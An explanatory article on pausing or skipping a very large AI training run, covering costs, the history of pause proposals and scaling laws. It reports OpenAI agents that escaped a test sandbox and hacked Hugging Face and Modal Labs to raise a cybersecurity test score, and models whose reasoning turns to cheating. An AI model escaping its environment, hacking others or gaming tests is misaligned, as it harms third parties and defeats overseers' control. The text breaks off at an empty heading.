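# Pausing or skipping a very large AI training run, and deciding when capabilities become dangerous

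## What is a 100-billion-dollar training run, and what would it mean to pause or skip it?

In a frontier training run, a company trains an AI model to match or exceed the most capable existing models. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips working together for months, and only a handful of companies can afford it. Some people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control, propose that developers stop for a safety review before one particular run, much larger than any before it and often imagined as costing about 100 billion dollars. The proposal is no longer purely hypothetical, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both held back large runs in 2026.

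People use the 100-billion-dollar figure for both the cost of a cluster of chips and the cost of a training run. A four-month run on a 100-billion-dollar cluster uses up only about 6 billion dollars of its value. A run that consumed 100 billion dollars would be roughly eighteen times larger, and nobody is close to attempting one.

### How developers make a frontier model

The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers that take in text and predict what comes next. The numbers start out random, so the predictions are worthless at first. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the developer runs a vast amount of text and other data through the network in batches. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Pretraining is also the most expensive stage,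 according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

After pretraining, a model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. The company then trains it further in reinforcement learning (RL) runs. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Next, the company tests the model. Some of these tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological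 weapon. If the company is satisfied with the results, it releases the model.

Real development is less orderly than that, because staff can use a new model inside the company well before its public release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, not only before commercial release, UA.News reports.

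Companies also use a great deal of computing before the final training run. They try out ideas at small and medium scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 500 million went to the final runs behind released models. Final runs took about 12% of such spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Still, a stop before the final run would not restrict most of the earlier work unless its terms explicitly covered it.

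### Who can pay, and when they decide

Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of computing power as of late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies, build most of the data centers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending on AI for 2026 at nearly 700 billion dollars. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

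Anthropic mostly rents its computing capacity. Since the end of 2025 it has committed 417 billion dollars to computing and infrastructure, under agreements lasting one to 20 years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It must make many of those payments whether or not it uses the capacity. At the end of June it held 131.7 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments.

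A developer makes two decisions about a giant run. It first commits to the computing capacity, and building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, as Fortune (2026) noted in February. The same article reported Amodei's worry that a company that overestimates its growth could go bankrupt because of the capacity it has ordered. Much later, the developer decides when to start the run, and it can change the date at short notice. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of its next pretraining from November to January.

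The safety stop discussed here comes at the later decision, when the contracts are already binding and the chips are running. The developer does not get its money back, but it can use the chips for other work, which makes stopping less expensive than it sounds. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, and that this would have been "pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

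### Pausing, skipping, delaying and pacing

Pausing a run means holding it until a date or until some condition is met. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will hold its run until January, and longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. A developer can pause an RL run as well as a pretraining run. OpenAI paused an RL run for two weeks, and its largest planned frontier run was still on hold when it announced this, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

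Skipping a run means giving it up and continuing to work with existing models, which more reinforcement learning can still improve. Something close to a skip has already happened for commercial reasons. Each earlier numbered GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. OpenAI instead gave it less pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because chips were scarce and researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same amount of computing.

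Delaying a release is a much weaker step. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A delay keeps the model from the public for a while, but thieves can still try to steal it, and its developer can use it to help build the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer holds before release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

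Pacing means slowing that growth without stopping it, normally across a whole country or the whole field. The word caught on in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are created within a jurisdiction. One of its proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving less for building better models. Raising that share to 100% would turn the rule into a pause on all frontier training, enforced on everyone at once.

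Pausing AI development across the field is a far bigger step than one company pausing one run, and using "pause" for both causes confusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and also announces Anthropic's delay. These positions are consistent because he rejects a halt to the field, while his company has paused one run and is continuing smaller research in the meantime.

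### The price of a cluster and the price of a run

Take a cluster, meaning a set of chips wired together so that they can work on one job, that costs 100 billion dollars to build. Suppose it lasts six years, or 72 months, and one run occupies all of it for four months. The run uses up four seventy-seconds of the cluster's life:

100 billion dollars × 4/72 ≈ 5.6 billion dollars

That sum leaves out power, staff and the cost of capital, and it assumes that the cluster loses value evenly. Epoch AI has a fuller cost model for a data center whose computing equipment draws one gigawatt, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Such a site costs 38 billion dollars to build. It costs about 8.5 billion dollars a year once the building cost is spread over the life of the equipment and capital, energy, maintenance and other costs are added. At those rates, 100 billion dollars would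 build about 2.6 gigawatts of capacity, and four months of using it would cost about 7.5 billion dollars.

The cost of the run depends heavily on how quickly the chips become outdated. If they last three years, Epoch's yearly cost per gigawatt rises to about 13 billion dollars, and the four-month run costs about 11 billion. If they last seven years, the run costs about 6 billion. None of these estimates includes researchers' pay. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of total development costs for the models Epoch AI studied in 2024, though payrolls are unlikely to grow as fast as clusters have.

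Longer training runs cost more, and training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch finds that extending a run beyond roughly nine months is a mistake, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. It estimates that better algorithms triple the effective value of the same computing each year, and that chips improve by 1.35 times a year for the same money. Combined, these gains increase the effective computing a developer can buy for the same money by a factor of about 4.05 a year.

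To derive the limit, suppose the model must be ready on a fixed date and the run starts L years before it. The developer gets L years of computing, but with tools that are worse by a factor of 4.05^L than those available on that date. The useful computing is proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which is largest when L = 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.715 years (8.6 months). Epoch's median estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs reach the limit around 2027. Even an 8.6-month run on the 100-billion-dollar cluster would use up only about 12 billion dollars of its price by the simple method.

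For a single four-month run to literally consume 100 billion dollars, the cluster would have to cost 100 × 72/4, or 1,800 billion dollars. That is more than two and a half years of the hyperscalers' spending at the 2026 rate.

Rental prices lead to much the same place. Denain and Wu convert computing into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

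They use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip and its Chinese-market sibling, the H800. They give a range of 15–35% for the share of that peak achieved in pretraining, and 1.50 to 3 dollars for an hour on one chip. At 30% and 2 dollars, the 10^27 FLOP that OpenAI passed up with GPT-5 would cost about 1.9 billion dollars. A hundred billion dollars would buy 50 billion chip-hours, and using them within four months would take about 17 million H100s. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that all buyers worldwide had acquired the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s through 2025.

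When people say a 100-billion-dollar run could happen this decade, then, they probably mean a run on a cluster that costs 100 billion dollars.

### The forecast of 2024 against the figures of 2026

Amodei did much to popularize the 100-billion-dollar figure. In a late 2024 podcast interview quoted by Data Center Dynamics, he guessed that most frontier companies were operating at a scale of about 1 billion dollars, give or take a factor of three. He expected a few billion in 2025, perhaps more than 10 billion in 2026, and ambitions to build 100-billion-dollar clusters by 2027. He started by talking about "the models that exist now" and ended by talking about clusters. Marketing AI Institute interpreted the 2026 figure as the cost of training a single model, while Data Center Dynamics reported the remarks as being about data centers.

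The forecast of 100 billion dollars for one run was much too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run to date, using Epoch AI's database of models. In July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Developers disclose little, so the database may be missing a costlier run, but the companies' budgets limit how much it could have cost. Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on all computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving its customers, so no run that it completed within those months can have cost 10 billion. OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to compute for the year. If all of that went to research, which it can't, and final training runs took a tenth of research compute, as in 2024, those runs would cost 5 billion in total.

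A less dramatic forecast has held up better. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, extended the trend in past costs and projected that the largest runs would pass 1 billion dollars by 2027. A record cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars in mid-2026 fits that forecast well.

Amodei's guess for 2026 was too low as a forecast about clusters. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon and Anthropic's shared site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts in operation in November. At 38 billion dollars a gigawatt, that cluster is worth about 39 billion dollars. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third at 824. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since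 August 2024.

No site is worth $100 billion yet, but some under construction come close. The last column below applies the same $38 billion per gigawatt to Epoch's figures for the finished sites.

| Data center | Planned power (megawatts) | Projected completion | Rough cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 | $86 billion |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 | $73 billion |
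| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 | $67 billion |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 | $62 billion |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 | $58 billion |

These numbers are rough. Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch projection that Fairwater would cost more than 100 billion dollars. Either way, the ambition that Amodei predicted for 2027 is real, and the first finished example is due in the second quarter of 2028.

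The owner of a data center can split it among many jobs and users, so a finished site doesn't necessarily mean a single run of that size. A developer can also spread a run across several sites instead of waiting for one to grow large enough. Epoch AI expects some developers to consider doing this once their runs can't usefully get any longer. A run on 100 billion dollars' worth of chips could therefore come before 2028.

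## Why might one very large run be a natural place to stop?

The argument for holding a safety review before a run of that size has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing models are already very useful, and tolerably safe.
2. A much larger run may produce a model with abilities that nobody has tested.
3. Such a run is rare, visible and costly, and the company decides on it in advance.
4. Nobody can steal or misuse a model that nobody has trained.
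5. So a review before the run costs less and protects more than a review after it.

It is unclear who first applied this reasoning to a $100 billion run, but the reasoning dates back to at least the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The 2023 letter and the people who built on it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 50,000 people soon signed it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known professors in the field, as well as Elon Musk and at least three research scientists at DeepMind. The signatories did not object to existing models, and looked forward to an "AI summer" of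 enjoying and adapting to them while experts wrote shared safety standards and researchers studied how the models work. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to "get independent review before starting to train future systems", and thought that point had come.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute who had also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, explained the choice of six months in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview from that April. The number went in and out of successive drafts. It stayed because rejecting six months would show that a lab was unwilling to pause even briefly, whereas a lab that rejected an indefinite pause could say it would gladly have accepted a short one. If the pause did happen, everyone would know that the field was able to pause.

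Anton Troynikov, of the database company Chroma, couldn't see how a six-month pause would help anyone who expected AI to end in disaster, and he suspected that it would benefit the companies already ahead. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, replied that only about five organizations could have trained anything larger than GPT-4 in that time. He said the pause would hardly affect anyone else and might let some rivals gain on OpenAI.

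Labenz has since come closer than anyone else in this debate to the argument above. He had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and concluded that it was safe to deploy, but only because its power was limited. In 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, he discussed calling himself an "adoption accelerationist" and a "hyperscaling pauser". He wanted people to use existing models much more and companies to stop making them so much bigger. He thought one more step up in scale would probably be fine, and that a "little pause" should follow if it had not come already. He was thinking of steps of ten or a hundred times more compute, and he didn't specify a price.

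By September 2026 he thought the time had nearly come. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026), recorded the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he described the moment as a "late sweet spot", in which models were extremely useful and a little dangerous. He was "reluctantly" moving towards some form of pause. In his narrow version, companies would stop scaling up frontier training, including reinforcement learning, but would keep building data centers, serving customers and releasing minor updates. A law requiring this would need an expiry date.

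### Are existing models good enough to stop at?

Labenz has argued for years that people could get more out of existing models. In January 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that there was a lot of value "waiting to be picked up". For example, an AI system could read through case files in Detroit, where he lives, and find benefits that residents qualify for but don't receive, which city staff have no time to do. Later that year he described OpenAI's work with Harvey, a legal AI company, which greatly improved GPT-4 for legal work without a bigger run. By his recollection, OpenAI added perhaps 10–20% to the compute behind GPT-4, trained it further on legal material and got a model that evaluators preferred to the original more than nine times in ten.

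His co-host, Prakash Narayanan, doubts that the economy could withstand a stop. He argues that investors have already funded the data centers due by 2028, and that OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow by something like 200–300% next year or "the entire stack of cards collapses". Labenz replies that his pause would leave the data centers running. He thinks that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could drive productivity growth for at least another year, and that customers would get the chips no longer used for training. This is plausible for one year but much less so for five, since companies that borrow and build on the expectation of better models would eventually have to explain why none had arrived.

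Nobody has a good estimate of what the world would lose in the meantime. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) knows of no great analysis of the question, and asks how much benefit people would lose per unit of time, compared with continued frontier training, if anyone could use the weights of a current top model and adapt them with a small fraction of the original compute. Harvey's results suggest that adaptation can achieve a lot in law, but nobody knows whether it could do the same for, say, drug discovery.

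The claim that existing models are tolerably safe has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

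People disagree widely about how bad this was. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, judged that such incidents were more than halfway to an AI takeover. Labenz found her view plausible but guessed that most insiders would put the figure far lower. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects rogue agents to become a new kind of nuisance, like computer viruses or rats. He points out that software has a finite number of flaws and that its makers can search for them before anyone attacks. Lee would like AI to slow down, but he does not want the law to impose a pause.

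If Cotra is right, stopping before the next run leaves a dangerous situation in place, and companies should also restrict the models they have. That would still be a poor reason to train a stronger one. The argument for stopping holds even if existing models aren't completely safe, as long as they are safer than the next ones would be and understood well enough that people can tolerate the risks while they prepare.

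### What might a larger run add?

No one can predict exactly which abilities a model will gain from ten times more training, so it is hard to prove or rule out that they would be dangerous. In 2023, Tallinn worried most about the ability to do AI research. He argued that once AI systems can develop new ones better than any human researcher, the most capable systems will appear without human help, and possibly without anyone being consulted.

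Developers have since moved some way in that direction. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios. Other evidence suggests that the last part will take a long time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

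Tallinn also tried to put a number on the danger. He estimated that each tenfold increase in the compute behind the largest run carried a 1–50% risk of a disaster that would end life on Earth. He took the geometric mean of the two ends as a single figure:

√(1% × 50%) ≈ 7%

The world could probably fit in five or six more such increases, he said, after which "we are more likely dead than not". His own figure doesn't quite get him there. If every run carries an independent 7% risk, the chance that at least one of six ends in disaster is

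1 − 0.93^6 ≈ 35%

and it takes ten runs to pass 50%. A different reading of his range rescues the conclusion. If the true risk could lie anywhere between 1% and 50%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, then the average is about 12.5%, and six independent runs come to about 55%.

This arithmetic doesn't make the starting range any more reliable. Tallinn gave no model or data to support it, and he admitted that hindsight made it hard to say what risk GPT-4 had carried. But an uneventful run or two since then is weak evidence that he was wrong, because even with a 7% risk, we would have a 93% chance of surviving any one run. The case for a review also holds at much lower risks. If a run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, it would be worth spending a few months to reduce that chance.

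### Why a run is easier to stop than other work

Tallinn compares training AI with making nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes enormous amounts of energy at a few conspicuous sites, but the enriched material is much harder to track. Pretraining likewise happens in a few giant data centers and produces a file that people can copy. He argues that governments that want any control over AI should therefore start with the compute.

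The number of companies involved has stayed small. Tallinn guessed in 2023 that roughly a dozen organizations could attempt a successor to GPT-4 within two years, but by late 2025 only the five companies named earlier were at the frontier. At each company, a handful of executives decide when a very large run begins, whereas an algorithmic discovery can come from any of thousands of researchers at any time.

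The comparison with uranium makes the proposal look stronger than it is, though. An enrichment plant enriches uranium, but a data center may be training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions, and satellite images don't show which. Outsiders would need the company's records or its cooperation. Cost also isn't a very good way to identify the dangerous work, since most research computing happens outside the final run and better algorithms can later let a smaller run reach the same abilities.

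Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the boundary even less clear. Labenz wants to know whether OpenAI did anything unusual to produce its escaping agents. If ordinary RL at large scale was enough, other companies will see the same behavior, and could do so without starting a record-breaking pretraining run. He would therefore freeze the growth of RL as well.

A defender can still argue for stopping at the large run because companies already plan it months ahead, so a review there disrupts less than a rule covering every experiment. The review would have to include the reinforcement learning stages, or a company could pass it with a modest base model and do the risky training afterwards. The ease of stopping a large run supports putting a checkpoint there, but is a poor reason to have no others.

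### Theft, and what happens to a stolen model

A thief who copies a trained model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make it up, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Holden Karnofsky, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, also worried in 2023 that a stolen model could look harmless on the day of the theft and become dangerous two years later. Engineers keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, for example by giving it new tools or better instructions, or by training it a little more. Even a model slightly larger than the current best therefore adds some risk, because nobody can test it with techniques that don't exist yet.

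Karnofsky thought that companies were a long way from being able to protect their weights and could not fix this quickly. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, even though he is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Karnofsky supports the idea that untrained models are safer, but he was much less sure about stopping only the large runs. The pause he wanted would also cover chip production and improvements to algorithms, and might last for decades, with small steps forward in between. If a government banned only large runs, progress might be extraordinarily fast when the ban ended. He still guessed that a US law against runs larger than the current best would probably do good, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger, but that an executive order the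 next president was likely to cancel would probably do harm. He is therefore at most a hesitant supporter of stopping one run.

His argument about theft also applies to existing models, which thieves can steal and improve just as easily. Skipping a run avoids creating new dangerous weights but does nothing to secure existing ones, and it protects the world only if no other company trains an equivalent model.

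Skipping a training run also means researchers can't learn from the model it would have produced. Anthropic's founders have long held that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some behaviors appear only in those models and because they are in some ways easier to work with. Tallinn, who was a board observer at Anthropic, called this a genuine dilemma but argued that researchers had barely begun studying the models they had. He cited researcher Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability (working out a network's internal mechanisms), many of which don't require a frontier model.

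Labenz similarly thinks a pause would give researchers time to understand the models they already have. A model's written reasoning sometimes goes back and forth between admitting a failure and cheating, and nobody can yet explain what determines which it does. He doesn't think researchers are far from finding out, and existing models already show the behavior. A larger model might show new kinds of misbehavior, but there is little urgency to create one before anyone understands the old kinds.

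### Does a review before the run really cost less?

Take the four-month, 6-billion-dollar run worked out earlier, and suppose that reviewers have a one-in-ten chance of finding a reason not to go ahead. If they find it before the run, the company saves the 6 billion. On average the early review therefore saves 600 million dollars. But when the reviewers approve the run, which happens nine times out of ten, the company still has to test the finished model, and so it has paid for two reviews. In money alone, reviewing first makes sense only if

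q × R > D

where q is the chance that the reviewers say no, R is the cost of the run and D is the cost of the extra review, including any income lost because the new model arrives later. Other work for the chips keeps D down, but a few months' delay to a flagship model could easily cost a leading company more than 600 million dollars. The claim that an early review is cheaper is true of runs that should never happen, and probably false of most others.

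Reviewers who assess a model before it exists also have less evidence than those who wait and test it directly. The early reviewers can test the previous model, smaller trial models and the company's security, but they have to guess about the new model itself.

In practice, reviews of finished models have been weaker than this suggests. OpenAI released GPT-4 six months after finishing its training, and spent most of that time getting it under control. Labenz reported afterwards that some of the harmful requests he had used in testing still worked, word for word, on the released version. Developers now have less time for testing. Angela Yeung, who runs product development at the chip company Cerebras, told The Cognitive Revolution that developers sometimes can't fully evaluate a model before release. A model might be able to solve a problem in a week, but testers with only a few days wouldn't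 discover that.

The better reason to review early is that it is safer. During a review of a finished model, the weights can be stolen, staff may already be using the model, and a company that has just spent billions wants approval to sell it. Before the run, the worst a careless reviewer can do is let it start. As a middle option, Tallinn suggested replacing blind training runs with runs that stop regularly for tests. Reviewers could then examine a real model while there was still time to abandon it, although the partly trained model would need guarding.

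### The objection that society sets the pace

All of this assumes that a new model's capabilities matter most. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the slow pace at which people and organizations change will limit how quickly AI has effects. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials that take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed the world.

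Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who focus on stopping large runs make the same mistake as executives who promise a century of progress in a few years. Both groups think a powerful enough model will overcome every obstacle between what it can do and its effects on the world. Kapoor and colleagues instead want a broad set of defenses, with much more attention to resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever happens at the frontier, so hospitals, banks and governments will need these defenses even if the next very large run never happens.

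The objection is strong against anyone who treats a pause as the main way to keep people safe, but weaker against Labenz, who wants both faster adoption and slower scaling. If organizations need years to adopt a technology, they lose little from a year without a larger model, since they are still adopting the current one. Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time".

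Slow institutions delay both the benefits of AI and the response to its dangers. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. Officials acted quickly, but only by using a very crude measure. The essay treats the episode as a sign that AI capabilities are advancing much faster than the institutions meant to govern and absorb them.

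Some AI systems can harm people who never chose to adopt them. A hospital has to decide to use a diagnostic system before it can help or hurt a patient, but Hugging Face didn't decide to let OpenAI's agents in. Nor do the victims get a choice when someone steals a model to plan an attack. The slow spread of AI through the economy doesn't protect against these harms, but delaying a more capable attacker by another year does.

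That year is more useful if companies and governments use it to fix software and secure model weights. Kapoor and colleagues want this kind of work done anyway, and the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted similar work. If nobody does the work, the world will be no better prepared when the larger model arrives a year later.

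## Why is it hard to tell when fast-growing capabilities become dangerous?

Time to prepare is useful only if it comes before a dangerous model does, so anyone planning a stop has to estimate when such a model will arrive. Graphs of AI progress aren't enough to make that estimate, because they show capabilities growing quickly but not the level at which those capabilities could cause a disaster.

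The most famous of these graphs comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein illustrates the measure with Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth in horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

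### A curve with no special point

If an ability doubles every D months, then after t months it stands at

ability(t) = ability(0) × 2^(t/D)

Every stretch of an exponential curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length. The point where growth seems to turn from slow to fast depends on how the vertical axis is scaled, and on a logarithmic axis the curve is a straight line.

A capability becomes dangerous when it is enough to exploit a weakness in the world, and nobody has a list of those weaknesses and how long each would take to exploit. Suppose two hospitals' computer networks each have an unnoticed flaw, and a skilled attacker would need 8 hours to break into the first and 40 hours to break into the second. A model with a four-hour horizon will usually fail at both. After its horizon doubles once, it has an even chance of breaking into the first, and after a little over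 two more doublings, it has an even chance at the second. The break-in times depend on the hospitals' security, and they change as people patch the networks or neglect to.

The danger is also harder to judge because the shape of the curve depends on the measure, even when the models are largely the same. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen in a straight line over the past two years. A third measure, the error a model makes in predicting text, barely moved for three years and then dropped sharply.

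### What scaling laws predict

Researchers understand that third measure best. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" are the same number.

Loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, along a power law that looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls this one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. A widely used version comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

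loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and T is the number of tokens it trains on. E is a floor, the part of the text that no model could ever predict. Researchers find A, B, α and β by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to the results. Training takes about 6 × N × T operations, and a developer who splits a compute budget C in the best way between a bigger model and more text ends up with

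loss = E + K × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

DeepMind's estimates were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which makes γ about 0.15. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times more removes about half. A hundredfold increase in compute used to separate one numbered GPT model from the next.

A company can forecast the loss of a giant training run from cheap trial runs, which is very useful when deciding whether to pay for the giant run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can also be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this doesn't show which skills the model will be strong at, because loss is an average over all the test text, and most of that text has nothing to do with any particular skill.

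Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on spotting a certain kind of security flaw, and that a model goes from giving the right token a 1% chance to giving it a 90% chance. It has more or less mastered the skill. Its loss has fallen by

ln(0.90/0.01) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.00045

From 2022 to early 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 in a typical year, roughly fifty times the drop from the new skill, so nobody would notice the skill on the graph. A big visible drop could also consist of thousands of small improvements in predicting punctuation and variable names.

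OpenAI's own history shows how little a model's loss reveals in advance about its capabilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its internal code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. From the first of these models to the last, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%, and few forecasters would have predicted research mathematics from that increase.

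Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, wrote in a reply that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

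### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued since at least 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. On several tests, models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size and then improved steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring, which gave no credit for nearly right answers. With partial credit, the same models improved gradually.

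A modest improvement in a model's reliability on each step can look like a sudden new ability to someone who measures only finished tasks. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, all of which have to go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61%.

Schaeffer and his colleagues make the stronger case about forecasting, at least where someone knows which steps to measure. Their point is less reassuring about danger, because partial success often does no harm. A hacker who completes 49 steps of a 50-step break-in has usually stolen nothing. Harm can therefore arrive suddenly even when the underlying skill grew smoothly, and only someone already tracking that skill would have had warning.

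OpenAI's experience with mathematics fits both accounts. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before solutions started appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Earlier models may have been nowhere near solving the problems, or they may have been getting 45 steps out of 50, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the failed attempts. thezvi also doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the jump, since many things about the models were improving at once.

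### A finished model can keep improving

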